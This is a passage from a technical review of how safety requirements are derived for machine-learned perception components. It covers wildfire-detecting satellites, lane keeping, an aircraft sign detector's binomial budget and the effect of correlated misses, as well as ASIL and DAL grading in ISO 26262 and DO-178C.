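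### The wildfire satellites

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to a planned group of eight small satellites that would watch for fires in Oregon. A neural network on board marks the pixels that show fire, and the satellite sends a short text alert to the ground before it sends the large images. The safety analysis identified two hazards: the emergency services miss a fire, or they respond to one that does not exist. It produced four system requirements, and the engineers allocated three of them in part to the ML component.

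| Requirement on the alert service | Requirement on the model |
|---|---|
| Locate an active wildfire within 200 metres | Mark no point 6 pixels (180 metres) or more outside the real fire |
| Inform the emergency services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None |
| Identify 95% of the active wildfires that the instrument captures | Identify 95% of the fires that meet a published threshold for labelling fires in satellite data |
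| Raise no more false alarms than the current service | Wrongly report fire in no more than 52 frames a month |

A fourth model requirement extends the other three across different types of land, fire sizes, fire intensities, cloud cover, times of day and seasons.

The engineers kept timeliness at system level because it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes overhead and how quickly the alert reaches the ground. However, the ML component must still process each frame within five seconds to keep up with the images, according to the University of York's *2.2.1.2 Defining understanding requirements*. The project recorded this limit in the operating scenario, so a reviewer who read only the ML safety requirements would not find it.

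The other three translations are easy to follow, but each depends on something outside the model. The 180-metre limit leaves 20 metres for all other sources of position error, and the project assumes that the satellite matches its images to the correct place on the ground. The model's 95% target excludes fires below the labelling threshold, and the project also excludes fires smaller than 30 by 30 metres. A model could therefore meet its target while the service missed more than 5% of all wildfires. The York guidance narrows this gap by limiting the system requirement to "visible active fires", which reduces the number of fires the service has to detect.

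The false-alarm limit has a more serious problem. The figure of 52 a month comes from NASA's existing alert service, which detects about 5,000 fires a month across the United States, but Hawkins and colleagues treat it as indicative for Oregon alone. If the new satellites raised 52 false alarms a month in Oregon, they would raise far more for the area they watch than the service they should match. Emergency crews could then ignore the alarms, which is one of the dangers the requirement is meant to prevent.

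The University of York's *2.3 Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* reports that the model found 99.2% of fires in internal tests and raised no false alarms. But an algorithm had produced the "true" labels for those tests and had probably marked some places as burning when they were not. Later tests on images of Tokyo produced false alarms, and the project concluded that the system should not operate in such heavily built-up areas. The model also cannot distinguish a wildfire from a fire that someone has lit on purpose. The engineers accepted this limit and had the satellite send a compressed image with each alert, so that an expert on the ground, rather than the model, could decide whether the fire was a wildfire.

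### From failures per hour to a lane detector's accuracy

The satellite's targets came largely from an existing service. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) try to derive their targets from a tolerable failure rate in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*. Their system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on an American highway at 31 metres per second (about 70 mph). A model finds the lane markings in camera images, a tracker estimates the car's position between them, and a controller steers.

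| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | Do not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames; do not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| ML component | Keep position errors, false markings and missed markings within limits, including limits on how long they last |
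| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, mean squared position error below 0.66 |

The requirements on the component have a fixed form, with slots for the operating context, the metric, the threshold, the number of frames, the probability of failure and the confidence in the requirement. This is better than "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions", which a detector could satisfy while being wrong half the time. The number of frames is particularly useful because one bad frame hardly moves the car, but a second or more of bad frames can take it out of its lane.

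Duration also makes the derivation difficult, because the same worn marking can cause an error in every frame. If errors in successive frames were independent, 143 in a row would be extremely unlikely even for a poor detector. To account for the dependence, Shahbeigi and colleagues assume that the chance of error grows by a factor of 1.05 from frame to frame, and calculate that the initial error rate must stay below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973. They then set the requirement at 0.889, citing test results and protections elsewhere in the design. This allows about four times as many errors, and the study contains no calculation showing that the protections make up the difference.

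The stricter figure is questionable. It can be reproduced by multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, but these supposed probabilities exceed 1 after the 75th frame. Capping them at 1 raises the tolerable error rate to about 0.24. The chosen accuracy would then be more than sufficient, but only if the 5% growth factor is right, and the study includes no measurements to support that factor.

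The position requirement has a similar weakness. Mean squared error is measured in square metres, so a value of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the perception requirement allows. An average can also hide a few very large errors. The study makes each link explicit enough for a reader to find such problems, but its numbers are not ready for use in a safety case.

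Shahbeigi and colleagues themselves discuss other difficulties. The same error can be harmless in one place and catastrophic in another. Some inputs may make the model fail every time, and no probability target can deal with that. If validation reveals such a failure, the developers have to remove it and repeat the safety process. They also leave the "confidence" slot, which should reflect flaws in the data, to later work.

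### Words without a complete definition

Even a sound numerical target would depend on what counts as a correct answer. "Pedestrian" has no complete definition (see Section 2), and a recall of 95% for pedestrians is clear only if people agree on who is one. Someone sitting on the kerb, pushing a bicycle or climbing out of a car may or may not count. The people who label the training images decide such cases one at a time, often without recording why.

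People do not always label the same item the same way. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81% of their labels were the same the second time. This shows that a careful person's idea of a category can shift within a month. The figure itself should not go into a safety case for a car, because people may label pedestrians more consistently than web pages.

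The choice of labels can also change a model's measured performance. The AMLAS guidance cites a study of retinal images in which three specialists first labelled by majority vote, then discussed their disagreements to agree on labels. When measured against the agreed labels, the same model had 30% fewer errors. A developer could therefore meet or miss a target by changing the labelling procedure. Structured labelling tools have made labellers more consistent, according to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, but a group can be consistently wrong about an unusual case.

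### Partial specifications, operating conditions and contracts

One response is to specify only part of the concept. Engineers might describe a pedestrian as a jointed wireframe that moves as a human body can, and check whether the model's outputs fit. They can also write precise rules for particular decisions. The AMLAS guidance suggests recording a pedestrian's position as the part of the body closest to the road, which tells labellers what to do with someone leaning over the kerb. Reviewers can test the model against a partial specification, but it won't cover every case. For example, a wireframe of a walking person fits a wheelchair user badly. Nobody has a general way to decide when a partial specification is sufficient, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins expect developers to need monitoring during operation to cover the remaining cases.

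Engineers can also tie requirements to operating conditions. In the lane-keeping study, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain into "partial operational domains", such as a highway in sunshine or the same highway in rain. Each set of performance requirements applies to one or more of these, and engineers add more until together they cover the whole domain. This prevents good results in sunshine from hiding poor ones in rain. Engineers can limit the number of divisions by leaving out conditions that do not affect the model, such as air temperature, as long as they record the decision. But experts have to recognise which conditions matter, so an illuminated advertisement beside a traffic light would get its own test only if someone thought of it. The approach also does not define what counts as a lane marking or a pedestrian.

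Perception contracts avoid part of the definition problem by specifying how wrong an output may be before the system becomes unsafe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, start from a set *R* of safe states that the system would never leave if its perception were perfect. For each true state *x* in *R*, the contract gives a set *M*(*x*) of tolerable outputs. It must meet two conditions:

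- **Conformance:** in every environment that the contract covers, the model's output for state *x* lies in *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** if the controller receives any output in *M*(*x*), the system's next state is still in *R*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is 30 metres behind another vehicle. Its contract might tolerate any reading from 22 to 31 metres, because underestimating the gap only makes the car slow down, while overestimating it could cause a crash. Such a contract relates more directly to the hazard than an average error would. Engineers can sometimes prove correctness mathematically, but they can't prove conformance that way, because the model's behaviour depends on light and weather in ways that nobody can write down. They check conformance on data instead, under conditions that experts have chosen.

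Miao and colleagues tested a related method in simulation, using 45 cruise-control scenarios in which the original system had become unsafe. The true state is unknown during driving, so their method works backwards from the model's output to the states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the riskiest of these. This kept the car safe in 33 scenarios (73%) and lengthened the corrected journeys by only 2.8% on average. They suggest that violations of conformance may explain the 12 failures. They used a second neural network to work backwards from the outputs, so the safety case has another learned component to justify. A contract about the distance to a vehicle also depends on a prior decision about what counts as a vehicle.

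The three approaches can support one another. A contract could set the tolerable error, the operating conditions could determine where to test that limit, and labellers could use a partial specification to decide what to mark. Together they would still not cover an unusual object that appears in conditions nobody listed.

### Current practice

Industry has no settled method for doing this. In their survey, Shahbeigi and Hawkins found few attempts to derive ML safety requirements systematically or to link them to system requirements. AMLAS and SACE set out what engineers should demonstrate but give little detail on how to write a good requirement or judge whether it is sufficient. One proposal in the survey links six kinds of system model through a matrix but does not explain why the linked items belong together. Shahbeigi and Hawkins prefer "satisfaction arguments", which state why meeting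 the lower requirement is enough to meet the upper one. They add that specialised labelling tools and requirements languages are not yet widely used in industry.

The links can also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers who work on perception for vehicles. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that have become incomplete, inconsistent or outdated and that someone will have to repair later. "Semantic drift" happens when a team retrains a model or adds a capability and the written requirements no longer match what the system does. A validation backlog builds up when updates arrive faster than the team can test them. Safety assurance can also lag if the risk analysis still describes an earlier design.

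One ML engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that a new version may perform worse in one respect if it improves something more important. This is reasonable in product development, but it can invalidate a safety argument. If a retrained detector recognises more cars on motorways but fewer pedestrians at crossings, its average score may rise while it fails the requirement for crossings. A team can notice this only if it keeps the two scores separate and knows which hazard each one concerns.

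Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of overdue validations and updating the safety case with each round of retraining. Their evidence comes from interviews, mostly in the Swedish car industry, and they do not claim it is statistically representative. The interviews show plausible ways for requirements to go out of date, but not how often this happens or whether it has made any vehicle less safe.

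## Deriving a numerical target for an aircraft sign detector

The lane-keeping study in the previous section tried to work from a tolerable failure rate to a model's accuracy, but the derivation failed at several steps. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, attempts the same kind of derivation for a simpler system, with mathematics that can be checked on a calculator. The system helps to stop aircraft from entering restricted areas of an airport. While the aircraft taxis, a camera films the scene ahead, a neural network searches the images for No Entry signs, and the system alerts the crew when it confirms one.

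The example comes from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Their system can also brake by itself, but Pai derives requirements only for the alert.

### Why a missing alert counts as minor

In civil aviation, a quantitative safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of a hazardous event, per flight hour, flight or demand. This probability is lower for events with worse credible effects. The hazard in Pai's example is a malfunctioning alert, especially one that fails to appear when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. The aircraft could then enter a taxiway in the wrong direction or roll onto a road meant for other vehicles.

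The safety assessment rates this hazard as minor, which in American guidance for small aeroplanes roughly means a slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in the crew's workload. The objective for a minor hazard is 10⁻³ per flight hour, or one event in 1,000 hours. The rating applies to the missing alert, which does harm, such as letting the aircraft roll onto a road, only if the pilot also misses the sign. Pilots look for No Entry signs themselves and slow down as they approach one, and the system is extra protection for when they are distracted.

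The same network would need a much stricter target if the pilot had a different role. TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *WG 114 TechTalk 2 Casestudy* describes three versions of a runway sign classifier that share a neural network. The version that only announces signs to a pilot who is fully in charge gets level D, the development grade for minor failures. The version that can also make emergency stops, which the pilot can override, gets level C. The version that supports an autonomously taxiing aircraft gets level A or B, the grades for catastrophic and hazardous failures.

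Every later number in Pai's derivation therefore depends on an attentive pilot. Uber's emergency-braking rules in Tempe also depended on an attentive operator, but the operator was looking at a phone. Airline pilots have more training and stronger discipline than Uber's operators had, but a safety case would still need evidence that automation bias does not stop pilots from looking for signs.

### The component's share of the budget

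Pai uses a fault tree to divide the objective among the parts of the system. A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted event, here the malfunctioning alert, and works down to the failures that could cause it. The cockpit warning system might fail to display the alert, the braking controller might fail to send it, other hardware might fail at random, or the ML component might not confirm the sign. None of these parts has a backup, so any one of these failures is enough to cause the malfunction.

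Pai corrects the original analysis, in which Dmitriev and colleagues treated a missing alert as equivalent to the loss of the alert function. An alert can also be missing while all the equipment is switched on and working. The cause is then a functional insufficiency, which a search for broken equipment would miss.

Aviation fault trees normally give probabilities only to hardware failures. Engineers control errors in conventional software through rigorous development and do not assign it a failure rate. Pai, however, assigns a failure probability to the ML component. The trained network is deterministic and always gives the same output for the same image, so the randomness comes from which images it receives. If the network gets 10% of the images wrong in a given environment, its failure probability there is 0.1.

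An average flight in this example lasts four hours, so the objective for the whole alert is 4 × 10⁻³ per flight. The original assessment allotted a tenth of that, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs the ML component misses. The aircraft passes two No Entry signs per flight on average, so halving this figure gives the budget that Pai uses, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, or one unconfirmed sign in 5,000. Strictly, this is a budget per sign, which equals the budget per taxi operation if the aircraft passes one sign while taxiing out and one while taxiing in.

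### Six detections in twelve images

The component raises an alert only after collecting the network's outputs for 12 successive images. It confirms a sign if at least six of them contain a detection, in any order, so it fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images.

The figure of 12 images comes from the time available for detection. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), the pilot needs three seconds to react, the brakes can decelerate the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared, and the network must detect signs from 85 metres away. At full speed, the aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and 20 metres while braking. If it has to stop by the sign, that leaves 19 metres for detection. By this rough calculation, the camera takes all 12 images in the 1.2 seconds the aircraft needs to cover that distance.

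Let *p* be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image, and *M* the number of misses among the 12. Pai assumes that *p* is the same for every image and that a miss in one image does not change the chance of a miss in the next. *M* then follows the binomial distribution, and the component's failure probability is:

P(*M* ≥ 7) = Σ C(12, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 7 to 12

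C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 12 images are misses, which is 792 for seven misses. With *p* = 0.1, each of these ways has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the terms for eight to 12 misses brings the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget.

Pai therefore requires a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image, which is a recall of at least 90%. The budget is used up at about *p* = 0.124, so this is the upper limit on the network's true error rate in operation. The difference between 0.1 and 0.124 allows for error in the tests.

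The confirmation rule affects the result as much as the network does. Requiring five detections would allow a miss probability of about 0.17 within the same budget, while requiring seven would allow only about 0.08. Dmitriev and colleagues chose five detections and a miss probability of up to 0.19, using a different distribution, and Pai considers their justification weak. By the binomial formula, that combination would fail with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the budget.

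Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each set of 12 images, which is the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. Three misses in a set exceed this ratio, and a network that exactly met the 0.1 requirement would miss three or more images in about 11% of sets, even if misses were independent. The ratio might work as a warning level, but it is too strict to be a pass mark for every approach to a sign.

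### How many test images

Engineers can measure the network's miss rate only on a sample, so they need to know how far the result may be from the truth. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average over independent samples can stray from its true value. The required number of samples η is:

η ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

Here ε is the largest error the engineers will tolerate in the measured rate, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The formula then gives 26,393 samples. If the network misses the sign in 10% of them, the engineers can be confident that its true miss probability is no higher than 0.112. At 0.112, the binomial formula gives a component failure rate of about one in 10,000 signs, half the allowed rate.

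This number is conservative because the inequality makes no assumption about how the data are distributed. An approximation based on the normal distribution needs only about 6,800 samples for the same tolerance and confidence. Pai mentions this kind of reduction but leaves it to engineers to show that the approximation is valid. With either method, halving the tolerance ε quadruples the number of samples.

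The samples must also be representative and independent, and independence is easy to violate. An engineer could collect 26,393 images by filming about 2,200 approaches to signs and taking 12 images from each. But if the 12 images are nearly identical, the sample contains little more information than 2,200 separate images would. The sample size in the formula is the number of independent encounters with a sign, which the number of video frames will usually overstate.

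### When one cause spoils every image

Near-identical images are a bigger problem for the confirmation rule. Suppose the network either sees the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. Its miss probability per image is still 0.1, so it meets Pai's requirement. But the component's failure probability rises from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.1, which is 500 times the budget. With two signs per flight, the crew would miss an alert about once every five flights, or 0.05 times per flight hour, which is 50 times the objective for the entire alert.

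Complete dependence and complete independence are both extreme cases. The images are about a tenth of a second apart, so low sun, a dirty lens or a faded sign that affects one will still be there for the next. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, state that detections at nearby moments are highly correlated, and show a car that a laser-based detector misses for three successive time steps, probably because it is far away and its black surfaces absorb the laser light. Suppose a tracking program gave a 99.9% probability that the car existed, and treats misses as independent, each with a probability of 0.05. After three misses, the probability that the car exists falls to 11%. If the program allows for misses that persist, it falls only to 87.5%. Assuming independence can therefore make a system stop tracking a real car, as well as making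 its estimated failure rate too low.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, report a measurement close to Pai's case. They used series of photographs taken as a car approached German road signs, and added simulated rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other defects. Their network misclassified 7.89% of the images. They then combined the classifications of successive images by voting, and after ten images 3.69% of the results were still wrong. If the errors had been independent, voting would have reduced the figure to at most about 0.06%.

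Voting halved the error rate, a far smaller reduction than independence would predict. The experiment probably exaggerates the dependence between errors somewhat. Most of the simulated defects stayed constant throughout a series by design, and the errors were wrong labels for signs already located, not missed signs. But real weather also changes little in one second. If 12 images reduced the aircraft detector's failure probability of 0.1 by the same factor, the component would fail for nearly 5% of signs, more than 200 times the budget. This is only an illustration, because the two tasks and voting rules differ.

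Even slight dependence between misses can exceed the budget. Suppose that on a few approaches one persistent cause hides the sign in every image, while all other misses are independent. The independent misses use 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the budget, so the persistent cause may affect no more than 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ of approaches, or about one in 6,700. An engineer could not check this limit from the average miss rate alone, because approaches affected at that rate would add only 0.00015 to it.

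Mixing good and bad conditions has a similar effect. Suppose the miss probability is 0.4 in the 2% of approaches affected by glare and 0.094 in all others. The average is still 0.1. Even if misses are independent within each condition, the component would fail for about 0.3% of signs, which is 16 times the budget, and nearly all the failures would occur in glare.

*The missing link* (2021), a template for safety cases about perception, deals with this by treating each condition separately. Engineers estimate how common the condition is, measure the rate of dangerous errors in single images, and choose a formula that links those errors to a dangerous sequence. The formula can differ between conditions. For example, the template treats errors in the measured position of an oncoming car as independent between successive images if rain causes them, but not if the car's reflective surface does,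 because the surface is the same in every image. For the aircraft, this approach would replace the single limit of 0.1 with several, and the strictest would apply where misses tend to persist.

Engineers can also define the dangerous sequence of misses directly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses an example in which a car's tracker drops a stationary car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and another five lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 0.1, a run of 14 would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is not credible, because one stationary car of an unusual shape could cause the whole run. A simulation study, *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), found that how long perception errors persisted, as well as how probable they were, significantly changed their effect on safety.

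### Pai's defence of the assumption

Pai accepts that the images are a correlated series and that the network's responses to them are not independent. Pai assumes independence only to set the requirements. In Pai's view, engineers must not assume it when they check whether the component meets those requirements, and must run the checks on realistic, correlated images. Pai adds that the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", because they follow mathematically from it, and that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, a network that is consistently wrong. Pai concludes that the requirements are the minimum that engineers should accept.

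Setting requirements separately from checking them is sound, and it protects the system as long as someone checks the right requirement. Pai's list includes the original budget as a requirement on the whole component, whose probability of not confirming a sign must be below 2 × 10⁻⁴. Testing complete approaches, with the images in their real order, would reveal clustered misses. About 15,000 independent approaches with no unconfirmed signs would support the 2 × 10⁻⁴ limit with 95% confidence. That would take a lot of taxiing, but it is possible, and the result would not depend on the binomial formula.

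The other two arguments are weaker. The requirement of 0.1 per image meets the budget by construction only if misses are independent, which is the point in dispute. A network could pass every test of its average miss rate on perfectly realistic images and still exceed the budget 500 times over, because the average doesn't show which misses occurred together. Random errors and clustered errors both lie between the best and worst cases, but clustered errors are worse than random ones, so the binomial result is not a cautious estimate.

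This problem is likely to arise when one team trains the network and another tests the complete component. If the training team receives only the figure of 0.1, it may meet that target and still deliver a network that is unfit for its purpose. The testing team would then discover this late in the project, or not at all if it repeated only the tests on single images. A more useful target for the training team would limit the share of approaches with seven or more misses, with separate limits for glare, rain and darkness.

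### A target of one in a billion

For the most severe failures, the figure is much lower than 2 × 10⁻⁴. In 2025 the American National Academies described an error rate of 10⁻⁹ as a common baseline for safety-critical systems that include an algorithm. They compared this with the 97% accuracy of the best program on a well-known image-recognition test, and wrote that existing ML methods alone cannot close the gap.

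Pai's formula appears to close the gap easily. With the same rule of six detections in 12 images, a miss probability of 0.02 per image gives a failure probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Meeting a target 200,000 times stricter therefore only requires the network's recall to rise from 90% to 98%. Almost all of the improvement comes from multiplying the probabilities of seven separate misses.

| Target for the component | Miss probability per image | Failure probability if misses are independent | Failure probability if all 12 images fail together |
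|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 (500 times the target) |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.02 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 (20 million times the target) |

Improving the network's accuracy helps much less if misses are not independent. Halving the miss probability from 0.02 to 0.01 would make the component over 100 times safer if misses were independent, but only twice as safe if all 12 images failed together. Even if the network made no other errors, a persistent cause of misses, such as a sign half covered in snow, could occur on only one approach in a billion. At this level, the safety claim depends far more on nothing being able to spoil seven images at once than on the network's recall.

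Testing cannot settle the matter either, because the direct test that takes 15,000 approaches for Pai's budget would take about three billion for this one. Regulators may not have to judge such a claim soon, since the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed AI rules that initially limit how critical an AI system may be, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

### Errors and conditions outside the formula

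Pai's derivation covers only occasions when a No Entry sign is present. It assumes that the scene contains nothing else the network could mistake for one, which is unlikely at an airport, where many kinds of signs stand beside the taxiways. As with the wildfire satellites, people could learn to ignore frequent false alerts. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without limits on false detections, and plans to add such limits.

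In the fault tree, the 2 × 10⁻⁴ covers any malfunction of sign detection, including false alerts, but Pai applies all of it to missed signs. Any allowance for false alerts would leave less for missed signs. Requiring five detections instead of six to confirm a sign would catch more real signs but also confirm more false ones. Independence between images also matters for false alerts, because a sign that looks like a No Entry sign in one image will probably look like one in the next 11.

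The analysis also assumes that the camera works, stays firmly mounted and correctly calibrated, and sends its images intact and in the right order. It does not yet cover robustness to disturbed or abnormal images. Pai suggests dividing the upper limit of 0.124 into one share for such images and another for ordinary errors. If abnormal images were allotted 0.03, only 0.094 would remain for ordinary errors, and a network that missed 10% of signs in ordinary images would no longer be good enough.

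A larger gap concerns signs in conditions that the training and test data don't cover. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, states that any performance guarantee requires the inputs in operation to fit the distribution identified during development. If all 26,393 test images show clean signs in daylight, they provide no guarantee for a snow-covered sign at night, however well the network scores on them.

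Checking the weather and the time of day would not catch every such case. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes images taken outside the approved operating conditions, images that fall within those conditions but differ from the training data, and images that the particular network cannot handle, which may closely resemble the training data. For the aircraft, these might be a sign in thick fog when the system is approved only for clear weather, a sign of an unfamiliar design on a clear day, and an ordinary sign that the network misses for no obvious reason. The ordinary sign is the most difficult case for the confirmation rule. Because the network is deterministic, it may well miss that sign every time an aircraft approaches along the same line in similar light, so an average of one failure in 5,000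 signs would be a poor guide to the risk for crews who use that taxiway.

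## What reliance on an ML component means and how standards grade it

Pai could tolerate one unconfirmed sign in 5,000 only because a pilot would also be looking for signs. How much a safety case relies on an ML component therefore depends on the whole system, and engineers cannot determine it by testing the model alone.

Reliance on an ML component is how much of the support for a safety claim would be lost if the claims about the component were false. Engineers have no settled measure of reliance, and they also discuss it as trust, criticality or integrity, which are related but different ideas. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system, whether or not the system deserves it. Criticality is usually how severe the consequences of a failure would be. In safety standards, integrity concerns how confident engineers can be that a safety function will work when needed.

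### One detector in two shuttles

Consider a made-up example in which two autonomous shuttles use the same camera-based detector. Each shuttle must hit no more than one in 10,000 of the obstacles in its path. In tests, the detector missed one obstacle in 20,000. The first shuttle also has conventional radar braking, which stops it for 99 of every 100 obstacles the detector misses. The second shuttle has no other protection.

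| Obstacles the detector really misses | Obstacles hit, with radar braking | Obstacles hit, without radar braking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000, as in the tests | 1 in 2,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 (over the limit) |
| All of them | 1 in 100 (over the limit) | All of them (over the limit) |

If the tests were misleading and the detector actually misses one obstacle in 1,000, the first shuttle still meets its requirement easily, but the second hits ten times as many obstacles as its requirement allows. The first shuttle's safety case needs the detector to miss at most one obstacle in 100, while the second's needs it to miss at most one in 10,000, which is much harder to demonstrate. The comparison assumes that the camera and the radar have no common-cause failure, such as both missing an obstacle in heavy rain.

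Reliance also depends on how strict the claim is. If the first shuttle were allowed to hit one obstacle in 100, the radar would be enough by itself and the claim would not rely on the detector. With the stricter limit of one in 10,000, the claim relies on both.

The two shuttles have equally accurate detectors, the same degree of autonomy, and equally severe potential collisions. They differ only in how much their safety cases rely on the detector. A more accurate detector would make the second shuttle safer, but its safety case would still depend entirely on the detector. Reliance can also be high when autonomy is low. If a doctor never checks the advice a program gives, the patient's safety depends almost completely on that program, even though it cannot treat anyone itself.

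### Integrity levels for cars

Safety standards do not grade reliance directly. They mostly grade the harm that could follow if a function failed, and require more rigorous development for the higher grades. In ISO 26262, the grade is the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). Analysts rate each hazardous event on three scales, which Abbaspour and colleagues set out:

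- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate) and S2 (severe, but survival is probable) to S3 (survival is uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high). It measures how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, not how often the failure occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) through C1 (simply controllable) and C2 (normally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

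| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM stands for quality management. It means that the function has no ASIL and that developers need only their normal quality process (*Safely Entering the Deep*, 2018). In the table, the grade is D if the three class numbers add up to 10. Each point less lowers it by one grade, so a total of 6 or below gives QM.

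Unintended airbag deployment is an ASIL D risk, while failure of both rear lights is ASIL A. Abbaspour and colleagues expect some systems to move to higher grades as automation increases, because drivers will be less able to prevent harm. For a severe and common hazard (S3, E4), a change in controllability from C1 to C3 raises the grade from B to D.

Engineers assign an ASIL to a safety goal, such as "avoid collisions with obstacles". The requirements derived from that goal inherit its ASIL, according to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017). The ASIL determines which development methods the standard recommends and how strongly. For example, graceful degradation, which keeps a system working at a reduced level, is the only method the standard highly recommends for handling software errors at ASIL C. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

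Analysts determine the ASIL of a goal without considering the safety mechanisms inside the system. The two shuttles would therefore get the same ASIL for avoiding collisions, even though one relies on its detector much more. The difference appears only when engineers divide the requirement between components.

### Splitting an ASIL between two components

ISO 26262 allows ASIL decomposition, in which engineers meet one requirement with two components that can have lower grades. The two grades must add up to the original one, with QM counted as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4. An ASIL D requirement can therefore become C plus A, B plus B, or D plus QM.

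This works only if each component can meet the original safety requirement by itself and the two are sufficiently independent. Independence means that a failure of one component does not cause the other to fail, and no single cause makes both fail in a way that breaks the requirement. Without independence, two components developed to ASIL B do not amount to ASIL D, however well their developers followed the rules for B.

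Decomposition is attractive for machine learning because it can assign most of the safety burden to a conventional component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes adding a safety monitor as a popular measure, after which engineers can treat the ML component as QM. In the first shuttle, the radar would then be rated ASIL D and the detector QM. But radar braking that fails to stop for one obstacle in 100 cannot meet a limit of one in 10,000 by itself. The shuttle would still depend on the detector to find at least 99% of obstacles, and nobody would have a reason to check that it does if it were rated QM.

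*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) shows how easily the ASIL arithmetic can go wrong when a requirement is split. It proposes pairing a complex AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a verified way of reaching a safe state and a simpler monitor, which engineers could verify to a lower level such as ASIL B. But if the monitor provides only ASIL B, the AI component has to provide the other ASIL B, and the monitor was added because the AI component is hard to verify. To leave the AI component at QM, the monitor would need to carry ASIL D.

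The sums are also only a convention about how carefully people develop each part. The rule that A plus A equals B does not come from failure rates, so it cannot replace a calculation like the one for the shuttles.

### Development assurance levels in aviation

Civil aviation grades functions by the worst effect their failure could have. These grades, called development assurance levels (DALs), determine how many objectives developers of airborne software must meet under the standard DO-178C.

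| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | None |

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) applies the same principle to ML components. Engineers choose a component's level based on how its failure would affect the system, and a component gets the highest level if an error in its development could be catastrophic. Unlike the ASIL table, this scale has no separate ratings for exposure and controllability. When analysts judge the effect of a failure, they consider what the crew can do, which is why the three versions of the TUM sign classifier got different levels.

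Aviation engineers can also share a requirement between independent components, but under stricter rules than car engineers. If the failure of all the components together would be catastrophic, the guideline ARP4754B requires either one component at level A or two at level B, and the others must be at level C or higher. An ML component in an aircraft would therefore have to meet at least the 62 software objectives of level C, whereas one in a car may drop to QM if the other component meets ASIL D.

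Components with the same level can therefore be relied on to very different degrees. A level C component may be the only protection against a major failure, or it may back up a level A component that prevents a catastrophe. A reader of the safety case needs to see the architecture as well as the level to tell which is true.

### Usage levels and technology classes

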